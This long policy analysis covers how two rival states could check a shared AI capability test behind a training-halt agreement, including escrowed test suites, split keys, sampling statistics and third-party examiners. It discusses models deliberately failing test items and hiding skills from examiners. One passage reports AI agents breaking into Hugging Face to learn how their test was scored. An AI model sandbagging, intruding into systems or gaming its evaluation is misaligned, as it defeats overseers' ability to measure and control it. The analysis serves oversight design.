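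The Chinese account of the dialogue is more general than Bessent's. The foreign ministry spoke of exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list model testing as a subject. Going by the public record, the United States expects an exchange of testing methods, but China has not confirmed one.

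Press accounts of the Shenzhen summit of 18–19 November mention no agreement on testing. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

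On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The two countries arranged another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Specialists had expected little more from the September summit. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks its modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He told a panel, as VOA reported, that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He suggests in EconoTimes that the two sides could start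 with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state research institute in Beijing, favours a similar limit. He wants the two countries to agree on shared terms for AI risks and on graduated responses to them, without sharing model weights. Shared terms would begin to address the first row of the table above. Graduated responses could also make flaws in a test less serious. If A had only to notify B at a score of 450, and only to accept a further inspection at 550, a few faulty test items would do less damage than if a single score required A to stop training.

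Bucknall and colleagues similarly judge common protocols to be an easier area for cooperation than joint evaluations, because a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. They still expect some manoeuvring, since states and companies have often used international standards to promote their own interests. A might press for item-writing rules that favour its own models.

Such an exchange can be worthwhile even if neither side can check how the other uses what it receives. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything important about the weapons. The United States therefore lost little by sharing the designs, and it would be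 safer if the Soviet Union used them. Similarly, B benefits if A gets better at noticing when one of its own models is dangerous.

The situation changes once B has to stop training because A has promised to stop too. If the two states exchange everything in the middle column of the table, B can run A's procedure on B's own model. But B still cannot tell whether A applied the procedure to its newest model, made the promised effort at elicitation or reported the true score. Bessent also spoke of testing before release, but a halt agreement concerns training, and A could finish a dangerous model and use it without releasing it.

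Common methods would give B a precise claim to check. When A announced a result of 540, both states would know which capability it had measured, how hard the examiners were supposed to have tried and how human experts had done on the same questions. But to find out whether the claim was true, B would need some access to A's model and to the test A had run. An exchange of best practices is acceptable to both governments largely because it requires neither kind of access.

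## Joint custody and escrowed test suites

A and B could also write the test together and place it in escrow, locked away so that neither can change it or use it without the other. They would agree in advance on the conditions for opening it. A would then know that B could not swap in new questions after hearing how well A's model was doing. Both states could read a sample of the questions, but the public would see none.

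The arrangement below takes most of its parts from nuclear arms control, where researchers have proposed escrow for lists of weapons and military sites. Nobody appears to have published a complete design for an AI test suite held jointly by two rivals. Harack and colleagues come closest. They suggest putting AI algorithms in escrow and opening the code after a few years, and their surprise checks require the author of a secret test to fix its content in advance, but they do not describe a suite that two states write and hold together.

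### How a joint suite would work

Suppose A and B want a suite of 1,000 items on weapons knowledge. They could proceed as follows:

1. Experts in each state write 500 items, following rules that both states have accepted.
2. Security-cleared experts from both states review the items and reject any that are wrong, off the subject or too hazardous to share.
3. The states fix each accepted item with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that pins down the exact text without revealing it.
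4. They encrypt the items and split the decryption keys, so that both states must act before anyone can read the suite.
5. When A's model is due for a test, A fixes the model too, with a code computed from its weights.
6. A and B jointly draw 200 items at random.
7. Both release their parts of the keys for those 200 items. A machine that both trust puts the questions to the model and reports the score.
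8. The states record which items they have used and retire any that people have seen.

A has to commit to one version of its model before the draw. Otherwise, it could learn which items were drawn and prepare a version that did badly on them. The machine in step 7 has to run the items without exposing them or the model, which is a separate engineering problem.

### Sealing an item

A commitment relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but changing "six" to "seven" in the flour question gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody can in practice recover an unknown text from its code or find a second text with the same code. Cryptographers call the first property of a commitment "hiding" and the second "binding".

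Hiding fails if the rival can guess the text. Suppose B seals only the answer to the flour question, "450 grams". A knows that the answer is a weight, so it hashes "1 gram", "2 grams" and so on, compares each code with B's, and finds the match on its 450th attempt. Longer texts are harder to guess from scratch, but if A has obtained a draft of an item, it can check whether B kept it in a single attempt.

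B can prevent this by adding a long random number to each text before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until B opens the item. A 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for A to try, so A couldn't confirm even a correct guess of the text.

The random number has to be secret for this to work, as an earlier proposal for AI tests shows. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) suggested publishing hazardous questions with hashed answers, so that anyone could mark a model without receiving the answer key. Each question serves as the added data for its own answer. That defeats tables of codes prepared in advance, but an attacker who can read the question can still try out answers. The paper therefore recommends answers that are obscure but unambiguous, and a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per attempt on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed, trying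 a thousand possible flour weights would take about 17 hours, and a state could easily wait that long. A and B can keep their added data secret because nobody needs to check an answer before the item is open.

Test makers already use commitments. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, published a code that fixes the values in its 1,200 test items and separate codes that fix the wording and the grading program. A and B would also have to seal the grading program, because otherwise B could make the grading more lenient without changing any questions. However, *MedPhysBench* has a single owner, and its commitments do not prevent that owner from reading or using the test alone.

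### What two nuclear proposals add

*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposed sealing lists of warheads that states were unwilling to reveal. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) worked out a fuller version for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete list of sites at the start, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used for targeting if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would write the complete list, hand over a single code that committed it to every entry, and reveal the sites one by one as the talks advanced.

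To produce that code, North Korea builds a tree: it hashes each entry separately, joins the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one code remains at the top. To open an entry, it reveals the entry and the neighbouring codes that an inspector needs to recompute the top one, while all the other entries stay secret. A suite of 1,000 items would fit into a tree with 1,024 places, and opening one item would take only ten neighbouring codes.

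Philippe and colleagues also wanted to catch omissions. They laid a grid of 151,200 points over a map of North Korea and gave each point its own entry in the tree, containing either a site or a sealed statement that nothing is there. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether its list included that point. If the list did not, inspectors would make a special visit.

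Entries can also have layers. North Korea might first reveal the location and type of a storage site, and reveal the number of warheads there only before an inspection. A and B could extend this method to test items, with the topic in the outer layer, the question in the next and the answer in the last. A could then check that B's items covered the agreed topics in the agreed proportions before anyone read a question, although B could still label an item falsely.

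*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system that replaces sealed lists with a sealed history of each warhead, called its "passport". Whenever a warhead moves, goes in for maintenance or changes status, its owner writes a new entry and sends the other state a commitment to it. The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the entry obeys the treaty's rules without revealing anything else about it. Each entry contains the code of the one before, so a state that rewrote an old entry would break every later link. At agreed intervals, each state picks some of the other's entries and asks to see specific fields, such as the location.

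Their prototype took about 33 minutes to produce a proof on a rented server and less than 25 milliseconds to check one. At 10,000 entries a day, 30 years of records would take up about 22 gigabytes. A test suite would need far fewer entries, so computing time and storage would not be an obstacle. Perry and Zhukov trace the use of commitments in arms control to 1990, when Richard Garwin proposed them for declarations of NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe.

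A test item could have a passport too, with entries for its writing, review, sealing, use and retirement. Neither state could then quietly return a retired item to the suite or replace one that its own model had found difficult. Nobody seems to have proposed this for AI tests, but it would be a small extension of the warhead passport.

Rivals may also distrust each other's hash functions. Perry and Zhukov hash every text with both an American function and a Russian one and join the two codes, so anyone trying to secretly change a sealed text would have to defeat both. Joining the codes protects secrecy less well, because a weakness in either function could reveal something about the text. Philippe and colleagues point to more complex combinations that keep each property as long as one of the functions has it.

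Both nuclear systems depend on something outside the cryptography. Inspectors can visit a declared site and count the missiles. Perry and Zhukov rely on each country's own warhead database, which they expect to be accurate because a state that loses track of its weapons endangers itself. B does not endanger itself if its test items are poor. When the states open an item, they learn only that its text has not changed since they sealed it, and an expert still has to judge whether the question is good. There is also no map of weapons knowledge that A could use to show that an item is missing.

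### Splitting the keys and drawing the items

A split key works like the combination to a safe that neither owner can open alone. Suppose the combination is 7342. State A holds the number 5120, State B holds 2222, and the combination is their sum, with the count returning to zero after 9999. A's number alone does not rule out any combination, because B's number could be anything. Real keys are much longer, and each test item needs its own key so that the states can unlock 200 items and leave the other 800 sealed.

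The lock protects the finished suite against changes and each state's items against use by the other. However, B's writers still know the items they wrote, and B may have kept copies. The two parts of each key also have to be combined on some machine, and a state that controlled that machine could read whatever they unlocked.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran a small trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic that required the consent of both sides. Each party could approve or refuse every computation, and the test ran in under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Trask and colleagues report that the model was GPT-2, which was years out of date, and that the test used a five-row sample from a biology dataset. So software can enforce joint consent, at least between partners with almost nothing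 at stake.

For the random draw, A and B could each choose a number, seal it with a commitment and then reveal it. If A chose 317 and B chose 845, the sum would be 1,162, and since counting would start again after 1,000, they would take item 162. The commitments would stop either state from changing its number after seeing the other's, so the result would be random if at least one of them chose at random. In practice, the combined number would be the input to a program that picked all 200 items. The state that reveals second could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the result, so the agreement would have to penalise refusal.

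The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests using a public source of random numbers instead. A state that had promised to limit its missiles would use the numbers to choose which silos to open so that satellites could see they were empty. Harack and colleagues apply the same principle to checks on how a data centre uses its AI models. The tested party would first commit to the records of its models' exchanges with users, and the checking party would then choose a random subset to examine.

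Custodians must also protect the tests from the model being tested. OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to learn how an automatic examiner scored their test, according to the research nonprofit METR. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes this finding in general terms.

### How far 1,000 items would go

Harack and colleagues warn that an escrow could contain a lie if nobody ever opens part of it, ideally at random, and that the lie might stay hidden for a long time. A therefore has to see some of the sealed items. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 are defective, because the marking is wrong or the question has nothing to do with weapons. If the states open 60 items at random, the chance of missing every defective one is

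(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (891/941) ≈ 0.04.

So the states would find at least one defective item about 96% of the time and could then agree on a fuller review. The check is much weaker against a small number of bad items. If the suite contains 20 camouflage pictures, the check misses all of them about 29% of the time. The states would have to open nearly 150 items to bring that down to 4%. The original check would miss a single bad item 94% of the time.

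The 60 opened items are then exposed, and 940 remain.

Next, suppose A's model answers 110 of 200 randomly drawn items correctly, a score of 55%. A different draw would probably have given a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin for this kind of luck is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The model's real ability could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 62%, and the run cannot settle whether it is below the trigger of 60%. If the states care only about how the model would do on these particular 1,000 items, the margin shrinks to about 6 points, which is still too wide.

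Examiners would need about 380 items to distinguish a score of 55% from one of 60% with the same confidence. To distinguish 58% from 60%, they would need more than 2,300 items, over twice the size of the suite.

The states could instead define the trigger as 120 correct answers out of 200 and accept some mistakes. A model with a real ability of 55% would then reach the trigger by luck about 9% of the time, and one with a real ability of 65% would stay below it about 6% of the time. A trigger with these error rates may be tolerable for deciding whether to inspect A more closely, but it's a poor basis for halting an expensive training run.

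If the states must retire every item that people see during a test, five runs of 200 items use up the suite. Opening 60 items for inspection leaves enough for only four full runs, or two if each run uses 380 items. A and B could make the suite last longer by testing both models on the same items on the same day, but then neither could choose when to test the other's model.

Hidden test items can be reused, but not indefinitely. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018), a paper about testing AI models before a sale, warns that repeated runs can leak information, because someone can compare what was tested with the resulting scores. In a simple example from Bricman, someone changes one answer, and if the number of correct answers falls, the old answer was right. Drawing a new random set of items for every run makes this much harder, because the draw can change the score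 far more than one answer does.

### What A and B could still do to each other

Joint authorship would show each state what the other considers dangerous. If a third of B's items concern the same production step, A's weapons scientists will notice. Bricman's method would partly solve this problem. Experts write questions separately and then try to answer one another's without seeing the answers. An organiser compares the hashed answers and keeps only the questions on which enough experts agree. If A and B required agreement between their two groups, both states would already know every remaining answer.

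The states would still see each other's questions, and they would lose the items that only one state's experts can answer, which may be the best ones for detecting a dangerous model. The method also needs short, exact answers, because two answers that differ by one letter produce unrelated codes. It would work for the name of a substance but not for most problems in laboratory troubleshooting.

Reviewers also remember test items after they go home, and A could train its model to fail those items. Dividing the items among many reviewers limits what any one person can pass to a terrorist group, but A can collect the parts from all the reviewers who work for it.

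A and B could isolate the reviewers by limiting their travel, contacts and later employment. Few scientists would want such a job, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult for a state to prove to a rival that it enforces controls of this kind. A more reliable solution is to let A's reviewers read only a random sample of B's items, which the states then retire. The drawback is that only their own writers check most of the items that go into use, and the SWE-bench and FrontierMath audits showed that writers can miss a great many errors.

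Training on one's own items is an even more serious problem. If A's model deliberately fails all 500 items that A wrote, it cannot score more than 500, and the trigger at 600 never goes off. Failing every one would be obvious, because the model would do far worse on A's items than on B's. But with 100 items from each state in a run, the two scores can differ by about 14 points by chance, so a deliberate gap smaller than that would go undetected.

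The states can remove the opportunity by scoring A only on items that B wrote, and B only on items that A wrote. This halves the supply to 500 usable items for testing each state, enough for two runs of 200 with 100 left over. Random inspection also uses up a larger share of the items. If 5% of B's 500 items are defective, A still has to have about 60 opened, now 12% of the supply, to reduce the chance of missing every defective item to 4%.

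With this repair, the joint suite amounts to two sealed national suites, and A again suspects that B has hidden a probe in its questions. The arrangement is still better for A than an ordinary secret test, because B cannot rewrite its questions after seeing A's results and cannot know which questions A will get to read.

Either state can block a test by withholding its part of the keys. In the system that Trask and colleagues built, the party that hosts the secure machine can also switch it off. The agreement could disadvantage whichever state blocks a test. If A blocked a test of its own model, it would have to halt training after, say, 14 days, as if the model had reached 600. If B blocked the test, A could continue training.

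An accident can look just like a refusal, so a flood or a lost key might force A to halt. B would then have a motive to cause such a failure by cyberattack. An outside body could hold backup parts of the keys, but both states would have to trust it. A longer deadline would leave more time for repairs, but it would also give A longer to finish a forbidden model.

### Replacing old items

A test suite that never leaks can still stop being useful as models improve. Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

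The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible to score on, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been only about 9% on the remaining problems.

Averaged over the 14 months, the rise was about 6.6 points a month. At that pace, a state's best score would go from 45% to 60% in little more than two months. If the states had agreed on notification at 450 and a halt at 600, they would have about that long to discuss what to do. Weapons knowledge may not improve as fast as mathematics, and scores tend to jump when a new model appears. But if negotiators take two years to write and review a suite, every leading model might pass it on the first day.

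A halt test exists to detect high scores, so they do not in themselves mean that it has failed. The suite stops being useful when every new model gets nearly everything right, because it can no longer distinguish a model slightly above the trigger from one far above it. If the states decide that the old trigger was too cautious, they cannot use the suite to set a higher one.

*MedPhysBench* uses a program to generate its test questions from a secret key, so if questions leak, the developers can get a new set just by choosing a new key. The experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that this can work, because changing only the numbers in leaked problems brought contaminated models' scores back down. But the new questions are about as hard as the old ones, so a new key doesn't help with a test that has become too easy. Practical knowledge about weapons is also difficult to turn into calculations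 that a program can vary.

A and B would therefore need their experts to keep writing new items. They could replace 200 items a year, seal the new ones in the same way and add them to the chain of records. But replacing items can change how much ability the trigger represents, because scoring 60% on an easier set takes less ability than scoring 60% on the old one. To measure the difference, examiners could run the old and new items on several older models kept for comparison. If those models averaged 50% on the old items and 58% on the new ones, the new items would be easier, and the states would have to raise the trigger.

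Each state will favour whichever adjustment helps its own model, so they should agree on the formula when they sign, before either knows whose model will be close to the threshold.

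## The case for a trusted third party

A and B could avoid much of the trouble of joint custody by putting an outside body, C, in charge of the test suite. C would write or commission the 1,000 items, guard them, run them on both states' models and report only whether each model had reached the trigger. The two states would agree beforehand on the capability to be tested, the elicitation effort and the scoring rules, and could publish all three.

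The best argument for a trusted third party is that somebody competent could read the questions without having a stake in the score. A would no longer have to take B's word that the questions concern weapons and include no camouflage pictures. A's developers could not train their model to fail particular questions, because nobody in A would have read any. The same examiners would test both models with equal effort, so neither state could complain that its own examiners had been stricter than its rival's.

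C could also make the items last longer. A and B would use up a joint suite in five runs of 200 items if they retired every item that people had seen. If only C's staff and a sealed machine see the items, C can reuse many of them. A yes-or-no result would also protect A. If A's model got only 120 items right, B would learn that the model scored below 600 but not that A was far behind.

In return, both states have to believe that C is honest, that it can do the job and that it can keep a secret.

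### Four kinds of outside body

| Body | What it would see | Whom it would answer to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral state | All the test items, and the model as it runs at a site on its territory | Its own government, and both rivals under the agreement | Either rival can put pressure on it through trade or security |
| International agency | The items and detailed results, through staff from many countries | A council of member states | The rivals sit on the council and can block money or appointments |
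| Private auditor | Its own items, and as much of the model as the developer allows | Its clients and the courts of its home country | It depends on developers for access and often for income |
| Mixed team of inspectors | Whatever the agreement lets each member see | The head of the team on paper, and in practice also their home governments | Members may take secrets home |

A private auditor is the quickest to set up, since such firms already exist. But a firm based in B has to obey B's courts and secrecy laws, even if that breaks its contract with A. With a mixed team, each rival has its own people present, so neither has to trust an outsider to notice cheating, but each also has to let the other's people in.

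States could also put an intermediary between C and the model. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which an international body judges only whether each state has written the agreed standards into its own law and enforces them, as in civil aviation. In another system, groups of experts from member states inspect other members, as in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Harack and colleagues expect checking parties to prefer direct inspection because it gives them better information, and tested parties to prefer an intermediary because it protects their secrets. A and B would therefore each want to inspect the other directly but be inspected through an intermediary.

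C also needs somewhere to work, and Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a neutral country, where nothing goes in or out unless both rivals agree. The host could still seize the building by force, so each rival might keep the right to wipe the data centre's memory at any time. Having several such sites in different countries would prevent one host from winning concessions by threatening to shut its site down.

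### Moving from outside checks to direct ones

A and B can change their arrangement over time. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could begin with inspections by credible outsiders and gradually replace them with inspections of each other. To ease the transition, a state's inspectors could put their reports into a cryptographic escrow that opens only after a delay. The states would then shorten the delay until direct checks had replaced the outside inspections.

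For A and B, the change might take six years. In the first two, only C would examine the models. In the next two, B's examiners would work beside C's, but B's government would receive their reports a year late. In the last two, the delay would fall to a month and then to nothing. This would give A time to see whether the examiners kept to the agreed questions before B's government received any recent reports.

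Delaying the inspectors' reports would protect a model better than a test, because a model that leads the field today may be ordinary in a year, but a question that helps someone build a weapon stays hazardous. The reports would therefore have to leave out the questions, however long the delay.

Harack and colleagues also allow for the reverse order, in which states check each other until a suitable third party exists and then hand the work over to it. This would suit A and B poorly, because they are looking for an outsider so that they don't have to show each other their models and tests.

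### How the OPCW uses its members' laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a third party that checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined. Its own inspectors collect samples, but it relies on laboratories in member states, including rival states, to analyse many of them. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 such laboratories in 24 countries, including two each in the United States, China and Russia and one in Iran. Many of the 29 belong to armed forces or defence ministries.

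To gain and keep this role, called designation, a laboratory must be accredited to an international quality standard and earn at least two As and a B in its last three proficiency tests. In each test, it has to work out which relevant chemicals, if any, are present in prepared samples. One laboratory prepares the samples and another helps to mark the results. Laboratories have 15 days from opening the first sample to report their results, a scientist at Britain's defence laboratory explains in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. The test also covers the chain of custody, the record of who handled each sample, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The most recent round, including the marking, ran from October 2025 to March 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

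A laboratory that fails can be temporarily suspended or lose its designation, and it gets no more real samples until it recovers. Four of the 29 were under suspension in March 2026. The OPCW list shows exactly four laboratories whose latest grades fall short, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The Chinese, Russian and Iranian laboratories had only As in their last three tests, slightly better than Porton Down in Britain and Lawrence Livermore in the United States, which each had one B. Grades like these give a government some reason to take a rival's laboratory seriously even if it distrusts the rival.

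The OPCW also checks laboratories' work on real samples. Lawrence Livermore's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* explains that a designated laboratory receives three unlabelled containers. One holds the real sample, one holds a control with chemicals that the organisers added, and one holds a blank of similar material without those chemicals. If the laboratory reports a nerve agent in the blank, its equipment is probably dirty or its report is false. If it misses a chemical in the control, it could have missed one in the real sample.

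The Convention also requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site, and the inspected state may keep part of the sample and repeat the analysis. Laboratories sign strict confidentiality agreements, and the OPCW does not tell the public which of them worked on which case. This makes it harder to pressure a laboratory before it reports or punish it afterwards.

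A government can reject a third party's finding even when the procedure is good. In 2018 the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different agent, called BZ, in the samples. The OPCW's director-general replied that the trace came from the control sample, to which the agency had deliberately added a chemical related to BZ. Russia still rejected the finding, even though the control had worked as intended.

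### What would work for AI models

Proficiency tests may be the most useful part to copy. C could train a small model to scale recipes perfectly but hide the skill under ordinary questioning, then send it to several teams of examiners and see which ones found it. Only teams that kept passing such tests would examine real models. The tests would give A and B shared evidence about how good each team is at elicitation, which they lack today, without using any hazardous questions.

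Control samples would work less well. C could give examiners three unnamed models: the one under test, one known to be strong and one known to be weak. A team that scored the weak model at 600 would have made a serious mistake. However, examiners may be able to identify a model from its style or simply by asking who made it, which a chemist cannot do with a soil sample. Automatic marking would help because the people judging the answers would not have to talk to the model.

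Splitting a sample is easier with a model than with soil, because every copy is exact and testing doesn't use it up. But each extra copy adds to the risk of theft. Suppose C gives two teams separate random draws of 200 items, and training has to stop only if both teams count at least 120 correct answers. The error rates for the joint suite then change as follows.

- A model with a real ability of 55% reaches the trigger by luck in one run about 9% of the time. It does so in both runs only about 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8% of the time.
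- A model with a real ability of 65% stays below the trigger in one run about 6% of the time. It escapes at least once in two runs about 1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 12% of the time.

If a third team settles disagreements, the two errors fall to about 2% and 1%. The better reason for using several teams, though, is to catch human failings. One team with 600 items would reduce the effect of luck even further, but if that team were bad at elicitation, it would underestimate the model on all 600.

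The analogy fails in three ways. First, a competent laboratory that follows the procedure should find what is in a chemical sample, but a model can underperform, so an examiner who fails to get an answer from it cannot be sure that it lacks the answer. Second, chemists can publish their methods without changing the sample, whereas a developer who knows the questions can change the model. Third, unlike a soil sample, A's weights may be worth billions, so C would have to guard them from theft as carefully as it guards the test.

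### What outside evaluators can see today

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is one of the closest existing precedents for a trusted third party. Companies give it access to some AI models before release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) counts 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025.

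UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first years, argues that state evaluators can draw on national security expertise that private ones lack. It also warns that the science was too new for the institute's results to certify a model as safe. A halt agreement would require something very close to a certificate, because B would treat a report of "below the trigger" from C as permission for A to carry on.

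The institute described three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and the report. Tests with more human effort take another one to two weeks, and the most thorough, with expert testers and sometimes trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks. Evaluators often get less time than that. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That was barely enough time for AISI to complete its quickest level of testing with a full report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

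Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, and the version evaluators finish testing may no longer be the one that matters. Under a halt agreement, examiners would face this problem constantly if they tested models during training.

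Time is only part of access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model:

- **Black-box access.** The evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. This reveals little about how the developer built the model, but hidden abilities are easy to miss.
- **Grey-box access.** The evaluator can also see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and can train it further. This brings out more of its ability, but the probabilities can reveal details such as the model's size.
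- **White-box access.** The evaluator can examine and change everything inside the model. This gives the most accurate results and carries the greatest risk of theft.

A wants a low score, so C would need at least the middle level to look for sandbagging. C would then learn some of A's technical secrets and, a few weeks later, some of B's. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. C could reduce this risk by using separate teams for A and B, but then it would have to show that both teams had tried equally hard.

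Outside evaluators also have to take some things on trust. METR, for example, had only OpenAI's written assurance that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance has some value between a company and a friendly evaluator, but it would have very little between A and B.

Hurel and colleagues wrote their study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, after three workshops with specialists from AI companies, evaluators and government. They found no accepted rules for matching an evaluator's access to the security risks it creates. Their framework names seven of these risks:

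- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of the model from knowledge of how the developer trained it;
- tampering with the model;
- ways around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen login details;
- access that remains open after the work is over.

For each kind of access, the study rates how serious each risk is and assigns technical, procedural and contractual protections to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, evaluators would see only what their task requires, and their accounts would close on an agreed date. The study also recommends a common language for levels of access, shared security standards and regular revision as threats change.

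One of its examples illustrates a risk of sending a model to C. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including the weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network without anyone having to break into Meta.

A and B could use much of the framework, but it has limits for a halt agreement. Google supported the study, which covers private evaluators but not government regulators. The risks it covers mostly concern harm to the developer's model. A halt agreement would also have to protect C's questions from the developer and allow for a developer that wants the test to fail.

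In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this immediately, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months, which would ease the shortage of time. But evaluators who share an office with developers may become reluctant to stop the developers' work. A rival state would gain from the arrangement only if the evaluators could report to someone outside both the company and its home country. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American companies, and either can withdraw its commitment.

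### Testing together, without the two rivals

A network of government AI institutes has tried joint testing on a larger scale. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the participants in the network's third exercise as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The United States and China are not on the list.

The exercise examined AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led one half, which looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin Chinese and Farsi. France and Kenya contributed new tasks, and several countries translated tasks and checked the marking. Britain led the other half, in which institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two existing cybersecurity benchmarks on two open models, and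 others helped to analyse the records. The participants identified the models by letter instead of by name.

The participants in the exercise shared tasks, translations, settings, results and work. They took most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and no country had to reveal classified questions or a secret model of its own. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about whether rivals would trust a common examiner with such questions or models.

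It does show how much a common examiner would have to settle in advance. One model became less accurate when the examiners made its choice of words more random, while the other hardly changed. The models had run into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated their abilities. Models that marked other models' work disagreed with human markers in about 23% to 28% of cases and were usually more lenient. If friendly institutes with nothing to hide meet these difficulties on public tasks, A and B will surely argue over them when a halt depends on the score.

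### FrontierMath and the customer with the answer key

A dispute over the funding of the FrontierMath benchmark and access to its problems shows what can go wrong even without a hostile state. Epoch AI presented the benchmark in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

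Only a verbal agreement kept OpenAI from training models on the problems and solutions it held. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and explained that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI earlier.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%, but there were innocent explanations. The released model was a different version, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems in its own test. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had cheated, because a good score looks the same either way when the developer holds the answers.

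Epoch's remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. If a model did much better on the other problems, there would be reason to suspect it had been trained on their solutions. This check is useful but rather weak, because luck alone can move a score on 50 problems by about 14 percentage points. A developer that gained ten points from the answer key could easily go unnoticed.

The case suggests some rules for A and B. C should publish its sources of money before it runs a test, and no tested party should hold any item or answer. The promise not to train on the test should be in writing, though it matters less if the items never leave C. Both states could also pay equal shares several years ahead, so that neither could punish C for a result it disliked by withholding its next payment.

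### Weapons experts and a very attractive target

C needs people who know what makes a weapon difficult to build. AISI gets this knowledge from the British state, and notes that detailed work on routes to harm often requires highly sensitive information. A neutral state may lack these experts, and if B lends C some of its own, A will suspect them of working for B. If C trains its own experts, it spreads dangerous knowledge to a country that may not have had any.

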